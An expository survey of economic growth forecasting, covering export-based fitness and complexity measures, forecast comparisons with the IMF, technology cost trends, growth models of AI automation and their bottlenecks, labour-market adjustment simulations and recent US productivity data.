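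The first step is to decide which products a country exports in significant amounts. If shoes make up 3 per cent of its exports and 1 per cent of world trade, the ratio is 3. Any ratio of at least 1 counts. The second step gives every country a fitness score and every product a complexity score, each calculated from the other:

fitness of a country = sum of the complexities of its products

complexity of a product = 1 / (sum of 1/fitness over the countries that export it).

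All the scores start at 1. After each round, the researcher rescales them so that the country scores and the product scores each average 1, then repeats the calculation. Here are the fitness scores for an imaginary world of three countries.

| Exports | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth, machines and chips | 1 | 1.50 | 1.83 | 2.02 |
| Cloth and machines | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
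| Cloth only | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

A country's fitness rises when it exports many products, and especially when it exports complex ones. The second equation uses 1/fitness so that the weakest exporters count most in measuring a product's complexity. Pietronero, Cristelli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Economic Complexity* that we learn little about a product from the fact that Germany exports it, because Germany exports nearly everything. The product is probably simple if a country with few other exports can also make it.

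Pietronero's group in Rome developed this measure as an alternative to the Economic Complexity Index of César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann. A country's score on the index is the average complexity of its products, and a product's complexity is the average score of its exporters. Pietronero and colleagues object that a country exporting ten products, with complexities from 1 to 10, therefore scores lower (5.5) than a country exporting a single product of complexity 6. The index also rates oil as complex because rich countries such as Norway export it. By their calculation, the index ranked Qatar 31st and China 42nd in 2015, while the fitness method ranked China first and Qatar 118th.

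The dispute became bitter in 2017, when Hidalgo and three colleagues announced an improved index that Pietronero's group said was the fitness method under another name. According to Pietronero and colleagues, Hidalgo's group accepted this but then argued that all the methods were much alike. China's ranking supports the fitness method, but a plausible ranking does not prove that a measure can forecast growth.

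### Where growth looks predictable

Cristelli, Tacchella and Pietronero (2015), in *The Heterogeneous Dynamics of Economic Complexity*, plotted countries by fitness and income per person and followed them from 1995 to 2010. They divided the chart into boxes and recorded where the countries in each box were ten years later. To forecast a country's path, they looked at where countries previously in the same box had gone. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz had proposed this approach, the method of analogues, for forecasting weather.

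Countries with fairly high fitness tended to move in the same direction on the chart. Those that were poor for their level of fitness usually grew, as China did. Countries with low fitness, including many exporters of raw materials, moved in many different directions. Cristelli and colleagues call the high-fitness region "laminar", like a smoothly flowing liquid, and the low-fitness region "chaotic". They doubt that the low-fitness region is truly chaotic and think growth there more likely depends on factors missing from the chart, so two countries in the same box may be very different.

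A forecaster can therefore say in advance which predictions deserve more confidence. The World Bank paper *On the predictability of growth* (Cristelli, Tacchella and colleagues, 2017) confirmed that five-year forecasts were less accurate outside the laminar region.

### The contest with the IMF

Tacchella, Mazzilli and Pietronero (2018), in *A dynamical systems approach to gross domestic product forecasting*, tested this against the IMF's five-year growth forecasts. Their forecast errors were about 25 per cent smaller than the IMF's, in a test that covered 169 countries according to Xu and colleagues. The two sets of errors were also uncorrelated, so combining the forecasts can improve accuracy. For example, if the typical errors are 1 and 0.75 and the errors are independent, a simple average of the two forecasts has a typical error of about 0.63.

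In *Forecasting countries' gross domestic product from patent data*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with 223 forecasts for the five-year periods ending in 2013, 2014 and 2015. They added a measure based on how widely other countries cite a country's patents.

| Forecast | Average miss, in percentage points of yearly growth |
|---|---|
| IMF | 3.22 |
| Fitness and income | 2.17 |
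| Patent citations and income | 2.04 |

These are large improvements, but Hellwig's finding suggests that the IMF's forecasts are easy to beat over such a horizon. The three periods also overlap and all follow the financial crisis. If the IMF was too optimistic about most countries in those years, almost any method with lower forecasts would have beaten it. Many of the biggest improvements came from countries such as Egypt, Tunisia and Ukraine, which had upheavals that nobody could have predicted from export data. A comparison with the world average would have been more informative.

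*Forecasting the countries' gross domestic product growth* (Angelini, Gabrielli and colleagues, including Tacchella and Pietronero, 2024) compared forecasts based on income alone with forecasts that added fitness, a similar score for patents, or both. The model with all three measures had the lowest average error at two to four years, and income alone had the lowest from five years on. The differences between these models were smaller than the statistical noise, but all of them easily beat the assumption that growth would repeat its last value. The fitness calculation failed to converge for 8 per cent of the observations.

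The patent score improved the forecasts for some countries, such as China, but not for others, such as India, which has similar fitness but less patenting. Angelini and colleagues suggest choosing the measures to suit each country. That is sensible in principle, but it gives forecasters more freedom to fit the past when they have only about 200 countries to learn from.

The method is also closer to standard regression than it first appeared. Cristelli and colleagues argued that regression, economists' usual tool, was unsuited to countries that behave so differently from one another. Angelini and Di Matteo (2018), in *Complexity of Products*, then proved that a later version of the method gives the same results as a well-known kind of regression that averages the outcomes of similar cases, giving the closest ones the most weight. This kind of regression does not assume a straight-line relationship,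 so the original objection still applies to simpler regressions that do.

Other studies measure how well economic complexity accounts for past growth. In *Optimizing Economic Complexity* (2025), income alone accounted for 9 per cent of the differences in growth, and adding the complexity index raised this to 19 per cent. That is a gain, but about four-fifths of the differences remained unexplained, even in the data used to fit the equation.

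### Hidalgo's theory of capabilities

For years the field had better data than theory. *The Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025), by Hidalgo and Viktor Stojkoski, shows that in a simple model the index correctly separates economies with more capabilities than average from those with fewer. *Across Time and (Product) Space*, also from 2025, reached a similar conclusion in a different way.

Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity*, then added growth. In the simplest version of their model, an economy's output of a product is

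output = product of [1 − q × (1 − r)] over all capabilities,

where r is how far the economy has a capability, from 0 to 1, and q is how strongly the product requires it. Because the terms multiply, one missing capability can ruin everything. Suppose that a simple product fully requires two capabilities and a complex one fully requires ten. If an economy improves every capability from 0.8 to 0.9, its output of the simple product rises by 27 per cent, from 0.64 to 0.81. Its output of the complex product more than triples, from 0.11 to 0.35.

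In the theory that Hidalgo and Stojkoski tested, economies reinvest output in the capabilities that their products use. For products that require little capability, the economies with the least capability catch up fastest, roughly as in the Solow model. For products that require more, an economy needs a certain level of capability before it can grow quickly. Growth is also path dependent, because products share capabilities and what a country can make next depends on what it makes now. Hidalgo and Stojkoski found patterns broadly consistent with the theory in international trade and in local industries in the United States and Brazil. They tested whether it explains which activities grow where, but did not compare its forecasts with those of other models. The theory might still help explain why fitness predicts growth better for some countries than for others.

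### The steady fall of technology costs

Some parts of a changing economy are much more regular than the whole. In 2016 Farmer and François Lafond, a colleague at Oxford, examined the costs of 53 technologies. They assumed that the logarithm of each cost falls by a fixed amount every year, plus a random surprise. If the surprises are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, a forecast made from m years of data for T years ahead has an error with a variance of

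σ² × (T + T²/m).

The first term comes from future surprises, and the second from misjudging the trend. Suppose a cost has fallen by about 10 per cent a year for 20 years, and σ is 0.1. In ten years it should be about 37 per cent of today's level, with a likely range of 25 to 54 per cent. Farmer and Lafond made such forecasts from many past dates. Once they allowed surprises to persist for a while, the errors were about as large as the formula implied, across very different technologies. The method therefore gives a fairly reliable estimate of how uncertain its forecasts are, which growth forecasts seldom do.

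In 2022 Rupert Way, Farmer and two colleagues used related methods to forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. In 2,905 projections from earlier energy models, solar costs fell by an average of 2.6 per cent a year in the 2010s, but actual costs fell by 15 per cent a year. Way and colleagues assumed that costs would keep falling as production grew, and concluded that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save the world trillions of dollars.

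The record since then is short and mixed. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, put the average price of a battery pack at $137 per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and $108 in 2025. Adjusted for US inflation, the price fell by about 9 per cent a year, close to the long-run trend, despite a rise in 2022. The price of solar panels roughly halved in 2023, partly because Chinese factories had made too many. BloombergNEF's 2024 survey found that electrolysers had become more expensive. They had the shortest record of the four technologies, so their trend was the least certain to begin with.

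Technologies with long cost records tend to be the successful ones, so their records may make progress look more dependable than it is. Nuclear power stations, for example, became more expensive to build in several countries.

Even a perfect cost forecast for one technology is of little use for predicting growth in the whole economy. If people spend 2 per cent of their income on something that gets 10 per cent cheaper each year, growth rises by about 0.2 percentage points. That contribution shrinks if the product takes up less of their spending as its price falls. Forecasting total growth this way would require knowing the cost trends of everything people will buy, including products nobody has invented yet.

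## What growth theory predicts from automation

Growth theory often predicts steady growth because people are the one input that firms cannot manufacture. If machines could do everything that workers and researchers do, some equilibrium models would predict explosive growth, meaning 20 to 30 per cent a year, or about ten times the rate in today's richest economies.

### When machines can replace workers

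In the Solow model, each extra machine adds less output than the last because there are fewer workers to run it. If machines did all the work, doubling them would double output. If such an economy saved 20 per cent of its output, had capital worth 2.5 years' output and lost 5 per cent of that capital to wear each year, it would grow at 0.20/2.5 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year, without any new technology. That is no faster than total growth in the earlier Solow example. Growth would rise sharply only if the machines that replace people were cheap compared with what they produce.

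Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated how cheap. In their model, technology never improves, and growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7).

When the economy invests 20 per cent of its output, the limit on the cost of an AI worker is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of that cost was also $15,000, based on the price of computer chips in 2023 and a guess that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If it takes ten times as many, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots. But they note that the cost of computing was halving about every 2.5 years. At that rate, an AI worker would cost a sixteenth as much after a decade.

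Automating research adds a second source of growth. In Jones's model, doubling the amount of research eventually raises productivity by about a quarter. If doubling the machines in factories doubles output, then doubling those in laboratories too eventually makes output 2.5 times as large. Investing the extra output in more machines speeds up growth. In a later version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would greatly raise growth in almost any model, but automating research alone might not.

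### An equation that reaches infinity

A simple equation shows how growth can speed up without limit:

dy/dt = 0.02 × y^(1 + s).

Here y is output, which starts at 1, and s measures the strength of the feedback from output to growth. The growth rate is 0.02 × y^s, the same form as Roodman's equation for world history. The solution is

y = (1 − 0.02 × s × t)^(−1/s),

which becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, after 50/s years. That is 100 years if s is 0.5 and 500 years if s is 0.1. If s is exactly zero, growth stays at 2 per cent for ever. The table gives the growth rate at each date, with output in brackets.

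| Years | s = 0 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% (1) | 2.0% (1) | 2.0% (1) |
| 50 | 2.0% (2.7) | 2.2% (2.9) | 4.0% (4) |
| 90 | 2.0% (6.0) | 2.4% (7.3) | 20% (100) |
| 99 | 2.0% (7.2) | 2.5% (9.1) | 200% (10,000) |

No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must stop applying before output becomes infinite. It leaves out things that hardly matter today but would matter long before year 100, such as the time it takes to build a power station. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that built-up land could grow nearly a hundredfold.

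A forecast depends on how fast growth becomes before such limits apply. If s is 0.5, growth reaches 20 per cent when output is 100 times today's and 63 per cent when it is 1,000 times today's. If s is 0.1, growth at those two points is only 3.2 and 4.0 per cent, and output would have to grow ten-billion-fold before growth reached 20 per cent. A model in which output eventually becomes infinite therefore need not give any reason to expect explosive growth.

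### Bottlenecks

The feedback is weaker if some tasks still need people. Suppose that an economy depends on two equally weighted groups of tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Total output is then

1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b),

where a and b are the outputs of the two groups, both 1 at first. If machines raise a to 10, the total rises to 1.82. At 100 it is 1.98, and even unlimited output in the first group only doubles the total.

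That calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved to the second group, b would double and the total would be four times its original level. In general, if people still do a fraction f of the tasks and machines do the rest without limit, output rises by a factor of 1/f if the displaced workers remain idle and 1/f² if they move to the remaining tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu use the second formula to argue that partial automation might be enough. If 10 per cent of tasks still needed people, output would rise a hundredfold. That is growth of 26 per cent a year if spread over 20 years, but less than 10 per cent a year over 50. "Without limit" is also a strong assumption. They estimate that all the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

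### Why weak links might keep growth slow

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make the most detailed case that bottlenecks will delay any explosion. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links", and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Part of their evidence is that computers' share of income in US private business fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. An input's share of income should fall like this when it becomes abundant but substitutes poorly for other inputs.

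With an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited productivity in software, which makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy, would raise total output by less than 1 per cent. Unlimited productivity in all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth. These calculations assume that the displaced workers stay idle. If the cognitive workers moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour available for them, the same formula would give a gain of nearly a half.

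Jones and Tonetti then studied how automation had contributed to growth since 1950. They had a language model list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate which ones machines did in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of later productivity growth would not have happened, even with machines improving at the same pace. These historical results depend heavily on the language model's estimates. If automation was half as fast as the model estimated, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

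Jones and Tonetti simulated a future economy in which machines gradually take over both production and research. In one version, machines keep improving at the pace seen in private business. Growth in output per person rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent above their old trend. The results over the next 75 years are nearly the same whether machines eventually do every task or 3 per cent of tasks always need people.

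In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. This simulation starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual US rate, so it describes a break with the present economy. Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect an outcome between them. Their March 2026 draft is preliminary, and they warn that the numbers may change.

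Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example of a weak link in research. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth will speed up only after machines take over the vast majority of such tasks.

### Feedback in AI research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with much faster growth. It divides research into sectors that help one another. For example, better software can speed up research on chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. The economy adds another feedback loop, because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to become harder to find.

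A simplified example shows why it matters that the loops' effects add together. Suppose that AI programs do all software research, and that each doubling of research effort improves software by 0.8 of a doubling. The better software raises effort by 0.8 of a doubling, which improves software by another 0.64 of a doubling, and so on. The rounds shrink, and research effort grows by a total of five doublings, including the first, or 32-fold. If the same research effort also improves chips by 0.3 of a doubling, each round is 1.1 times as large as the one before, and progress keeps speeding up.

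In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research, and only 5 per cent of tasks in other sectors, led to infinite output within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These are judgments about AI progress, and faster AI progress need not mean equally fast economic growth.

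### How fast the bottleneck shrinks

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes their disagreement largely to economists' belief in weak links. But growth can also explode in Jones and Tonetti's model, and Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The two papers differ because they make different assumptions about how quickly machines take over the tasks that people still do. Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation continues the pace of automation of the past 70 years, whereas Davidson and colleagues' simulation starts with a whole field of research already automated.

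Under the bottleneck formula, halving the share of tasks that people do multiplies output by about 2.7 if the elasticity is 0.3, and by four if it is 0.5. Both results assume that workers move to the remaining tasks and that machines improve fast enough to keep labour's share of income constant. The table converts these gains into yearly growth of output per person.

| Time to halve the share of tasks that people do | Growth if the elasticity is 0.3 | Growth if the elasticity is 0.5 |
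|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 20 years | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| 10 years | 10.4% | 14.9% |
| 5 years | 21.9% | 32.0% |

In Jones and Tonetti's data, the human share fell from 67 to 19 per cent in 73 years, halving about every 40 years. Explosive growth would require it to halve about every five years. The elasticity changes growth by less than half within each row of the table, while the speed of automation changes it about ninefold from the top row to the bottom.

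Permanent bottlenecks would eventually end the acceleration. If the human share fell from 19 to 5 per cent and then stopped, output would rise by a factor of about 6.7. Growth would later settle at the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year. But if the fall took ten years, growth would average 21 per cent a year during that decade. Over 30 years, it would average less than 7 per cent.

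### The GATE model

The models so far mostly take the progress of AI as given, or infer it from past automation. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), by a research group that studies trends in AI, instead links AI progress to investment. The simulation has three parts:

- Spending on chips, data centres and research determines how much effective computing power is available, meaning computing power adjusted for better software.
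- That computing power determines what share of tasks AI can do and how many AI workers are available for each.
- Human workers, AI workers and other capital produce output, and some of that output pays for more chips and research.

An imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions, aiming to maximise the value of people's present and future consumption. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much computing power each further step in automation will need. Epoch AI considers this approach a reasonable guide if markets are competitive, but acknowledges that it probably overstates investment because private firms capture only part of the value of their research. Users can switch on corrections for research that firms undervalue and for uncertainty about how far automation will go.

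Expanding quickly is expensive in the model. With one possible setting, increasing the stock of machines by 5 per cent in a year costs 5.25 per cent of the stock's value, but increasing it by 50 per cent costs 75 per cent. This reduces the incentive to build everything at once.

Users choose the assumptions on a website and see year-by-year paths for world output, consumption, investment, the share of tasks automated, the size of the largest AI training run, and the efficiency of chips and software. They can also add a fixed input such as land, or cap the size of training runs to simulate regulation. The result is a range of scenarios, so nobody can score it as a single forecast.

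In GATE, AI does not improve medicine, materials or any other technology outside AI itself. This leaves out the feedback that produces infinities in other models. Epoch AI explains that including it would often make future consumption unlimited, so the model's planner could not compare one plan with another. Without this feedback, growth tends to level off once machines do everything. The levelling off results from the omission, so it is not evidence that growth would really stop speeding up.

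### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine reasons why AI might not cause explosive growth even if it could do nearly all human work. They rated how likely each was to prevent such growth.

| Objection | Their main reply | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | Rules would have to hold almost worldwide for decades | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital will run short | There is room for large increases first | Unlikely |
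| Automation will be slow | The last tasks to be automated add the most | Unlikely |
| AI will be hard to control or trust | This would have to leave a large share of tasks to people | Unlikely |
| Official statistics will miss the growth | Past errors were mostly small and not in one direction | Unlikely |
| Research will be harder than expected | Cheap AI workers could raise growth without it | Very unlikely |
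| People will prefer human services | Output could rise eightfold even if this covered a quarter of tasks | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics sets limits | The limits are too far away to matter at first | Very unlikely |

Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even, given AI that can do nearly all tasks. Several obstacles can together make the odds this low even if each is unlikely to prevent such growth. If five independent obstacles each had a 15 per cent chance of preventing it, the chance that at least one did so would be 56 per cent. They point out that the obstacles are probably related, which lowers the combined chance. For instance, if tasks substitute poorly for one another, several of the objections become stronger together.

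They reply that slow automation could still end in a burst of growth, because automating a task raises output more when humans have fewer tasks left. Suppose that machines take over 1 per cent of all tasks each year and the elasticity is 0.5. Output rises by 4 per cent when the human share of tasks falls from 50 to 49 per cent, and by 56 per cent when it falls from 5 to 4 per cent. The burst might not happen if the last tasks took much longer to automate than the others. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that physical work, which may be hard for robots to learn, could plausibly cause such a delay.

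On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu point out that England tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. People smuggled them out anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. The comparison is imperfect, as they partly concede, because a large data centre is harder to hide than a set of blueprints. They expect control to become harder as better software reduces the computing power needed.

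The annual growth implied by the eightfold gain in the table also depends on how long the gain takes. It is 23 per cent if the gain takes ten years, but about 7 per cent if it takes 30. A preference for human teachers or nurses could therefore prevent explosive growth if machines took over the other tasks gradually.

### Knife edges and extrapolation

Samuel Hammond objects to the mathematics behind forecasts of explosive growth in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation. In the simplest model with full automation, growth is steady only if doubling the machines exactly doubles output. Growth fades if output rises slightly less than that, and output accelerates toward infinity if it rises slightly more. Hammond considers the explosive forecasts a trivial consequence of this sensitivity, and adds that economists have barely measured how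 strong the increasing returns from ideas are.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that automated research greatly lowers the threshold for growth to speed up. With the research returns that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the United States, doubling the machines needs to raise output by only about 60 per cent. They estimate that the actual increase would be well above that. Hammond expects the returns to research to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major breakthrough. That is possible, since nobody has a good reason to think that these returns are constant. But Erdil and Besiroglu's argument from cheap AI workers does not depend on any returns to research.

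Steady growth is a knife-edge case too, since growth in the equation above stays at 2 per cent only if s is exactly zero. Jones and Tonetti's model has a similar threshold at Φ = 1, where Φ measures the strength of all the feedback. If the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, long-run growth is Φn/(1 − Φ) when Φ is below 1, where n is population growth, and has no limit when Φ is 1 or more. With n at 1 per cent, growth is eventually 9 per cent a year when Φ is 0.90 and 19 per cent when it is 0.95. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 for private business, which is too close to 1 to tell whether the true value is above or below it.

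A forecaster who cares about the next few decades does not need to know whether s is zero or slightly positive. After 50 years, growth in the simple equation is 2.0 per cent if s is zero and 2.2 per cent if s is 0.1, although only the second path leads to infinity. The paths differ sharply only in the distant future, where the equation is least reliable.

Hammond also doubts that demand would keep up. Machines can already pour coffee, but people in Washington still pay baristas, and rich people have no more hours to enjoy things than anyone else. This could limit spending on some goods, but it does less to limit investment, research or better medicine, which also count towards output.

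Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, doubts that economists can extrapolate their models this far. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this as a reason not to be confident in explosive growth. But forecasting continued 2 per cent growth under full automation is also an extrapolation, because the 2 per cent record comes from a period when firms could not turn output into more workers. World growth sped up in earlier centuries, when more output supported more people.

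Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour have the same limitation, because they come from economies in which people earned most of the income. Nobody has measured how well machines substitute for people when people do only one task in fifty. Better data on how quickly the human share of tasks is shrinking would help more than another long simulation. Jones and Tonetti had to rely on a language model's judgment for that rate.

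## What adjustment models and early data say about automation

Under the bottleneck formula, automation raises output much more if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks than if they stay idle. In long-run growth models, these workers usually move at once. Adjustment models track the move period by period, and early data on AI give some idea of how far the change has gone.

### Displaced workers and related jobs

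*Automation and occupational mobility* (Del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2019) presents an agent-based model of the US labour market with 464 occupations. It uses records of Americans who changed jobs between 2010 and 2017 to estimate how likely someone leaving one occupation is to enter each of the others. Workers in the model can make only the moves between occupations that appear in these records.

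In each period some workers lose their jobs, employers open vacancies, and every unemployed worker applies for one. An employer with several applicants picks one at random. Each occupation then changes as follows, with unemployed people counted in the occupation they last worked in:

employed next period = employed now − workers dismissed + workers hired

unemployed next period = unemployed now + workers dismissed − those who find work anywhere

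vacancies next period = vacancies now + vacancies opened − vacancies filled.

The chance that a worker applies to an occupation is proportional to its number of vacancies times the ease of moving there. Suppose the ease of moving for an unemployed dispatcher is 0.6 for other dispatching jobs, 0.4 for office work and zero for nursing. With 10 dispatching vacancies and 30 office vacancies, the products are 6 and 12, so the dispatcher applies for office work two times in three and never applies for nursing, however many vacancies it has.

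Even without such barriers, some vacancies attract several applicants and others none. If 100 people each apply for one of 100 vacancies at random, about 63 find work. If 80 of them can apply only for 20 of the vacancies, and the other 20 people can apply only for the remaining 80, about 37 find work.

In the model, automation changes the target number of jobs for each occupation. Employers dismiss more workers than usual when an occupation has more jobs than its target, and open more vacancies than usual when it has fewer. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues set the targets using Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimates of how likely it is that computers could do each occupation's work. They spread the change in targets over 30 years, with most of it happening within about ten, and assumed that shorter working hours would keep the total number of jobs constant.

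| | Before automation | At the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, with actual routes between jobs | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| Unemployment, if anyone can move anywhere | 4.1% | 4.7% |
| Long-term unemployment, with actual routes | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Long-term unemployment, if anyone can move anywhere | 1.0% | about 1.0% |

The people who stay unemployed are mostly those whose likely next jobs are also disappearing. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides have the same estimated risk of automation, 72 per cent, so a list of occupations at risk would not distinguish between them. In the simulation, however, long-term unemployment rises by 19 per cent among dispatchers and falls by about as much among pharmacy aides.

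The model leaves out wages, distance and new occupations. It also treats Frey and Osborne's estimate of the chance that a computer could do a job as the share of those jobs that will disappear, which they did not claim. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose several of the model's settings to match US unemployment and vacancies from 2008 to 2018, so its good fit to those years does not test how well it forecasts.

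If output fell in proportion to employment, it would be about 1.5 per cent lower at the peak, a loss of less than a year's normal growth. Unemployment eventually settles at 5.1 per cent, slightly below where it began. The slump could be deeper if automation moved as fast as explosive growth would require, since few people retrain that quickly.

### Checking ideas and finding customers

A newer simulation starts from research. Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, adds the cost of checking new ideas, through peer review or prototypes for example. If K is the stock of ideas, then

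change in K = c × K^φ − κ × K^θ.

The first term is the flow of new ideas, where c depends on the number of researchers and the quality of AI. The second is the effort of sorting good ideas from bad. With Tritsaris's standard values, φ is 0.5 and θ is 2, so as K rises, this effort grows faster than the flow of new ideas, and K eventually stops growing. Doubling c would eventually raise K by 59 per cent and output by 15 per cent, but growth from ideas would still stop.

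Growth can explode only if φ is above 1, and the model keeps φ at 1 or below. With a constant c, growth is therefore steady at best, so Tritsaris's claim that growth goes to infinity if φ is larger than θ does not follow.

In Tritsaris's 500 simulations, a planner maximises output over time by choosing how far to automate and how many people do research, so the model is not adaptive. Tritsaris analysed only the runs in which wages and labour's share of income had settled, so the results cannot show how often such an economy settles. The model's settings are typical values from other studies, and Tritsaris did not test its growth rates against real ones.

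*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) studies weak demand using another model in which firms assign tasks to people or AI. In this model, the economy slumps if AI improves fast enough while institutions adapt slowly and governments redistribute too little. Much depends on how quickly firms adopt AI. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, and the rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes 22 years at a speed of 0.2 a year but only five and a half at 0.8. Slower adoption gives governments and workers more time to respond.

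Agent-based work on AI has only begun. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) mentions research in progress that combines agents with a standard equilibrium model to study taxes, trade and new technology. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates AI adoption, and *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026) simulates wages. *Economic World Model* (2026) reviews earlier work in which simulated households, firms and governments learn by trial and error. No agent-based model appears to have produced a tested forecast of growth from AI yet.

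### Which mechanisms last

Most of these mechanisms change when the gains from automation arrive. They change long-run growth only if they also affect invention.

| Mechanism | Effect during the transition | Long-run growth changes if |
|---|---|---|
| Slow retraining | More unemployment, less output | fewer people end up in research |
| Weak demand | A slump | firms cut research when sales fall |
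| Uneven adoption | Gains arrive later | new inventions need experience with the old ones |
| Entry of new firms | Better methods spread sooner | newcomers find methods that older firms would miss |

Suppose a technology makes every firm that adopts it 20 per cent more productive. It adds about 1.8 percentage points to yearly growth if adoption takes ten years and less than half a point if it takes forty, though output ends up 20 per cent higher in both cases.

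The models differ most in how weak demand affects technological progress. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* assumes that AI improves at a fixed rate, so even a deep slump does not slow it. In the model by Dosi and colleagues, firms spend a fixed share of their sales on research, so a slump reduces later productivity. AI companies pay for much of their research with investors' money, which might fall even faster than sales in a slump. Evidence on how research budgets respond to a fall in share prices would therefore help to choose between the two assumptions.

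The entry of new firms gets the least attention in the newer work. The occupation model has no separate firms, and in Tritsaris's model a planner decides for the whole economy. Evolutionary models include entry, but they predate AI workers. If AI lets three people run a business that used to need thirty, entry could become much easier, though large firms may also get better terms for computing power.

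### Building AI and using it

So far, AI has affected output mainly through spending on data centres and the equipment inside them. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts this spending at about 2.5 per cent of US GDP, or $840 billion a year. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that it will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 per cent of GDP a year.

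Furman, a former White House economist, estimated the effect with the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy, which has 284 equations. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumed 75 per cent of the extra equipment and construction came from abroad, which leaves about 0.3 per cent of GDP for American producers. In the simulation, this spending also raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent. Adding the rise in share prices, which makes shareholders spend more, brought the total to 0.6 per cent.

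These figures leave out any gain from using AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody finds a use for its chips, and software that saves every office worker an hour a day could raise productivity with hardly any new construction.

People in Furman's simulation form their expectations from past patterns in the data, so it does not rely on rational expectations. If the boom ended and the share price gains vanished, growth in the simulation would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. Booms and busts are nearly symmetric in this simulation, but in Farmer's model of bank borrowing, prices climb slowly and then crash. Furman's estimate could therefore be too low if investors have borrowed heavily against AI shares.

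### The productivity figures

US output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In manufacturing it rose by only 0.3 per cent. Quarterly figures are volatile. The increase over the whole year was 2.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the previous three quarters averaged an annual rate of about 1.6 per cent.

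Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment or use it more intensively, without any improvement in technology. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes these effects. That measure grew by just 0.07 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 per cent. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find only small effects of AI on productivity. They report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread.

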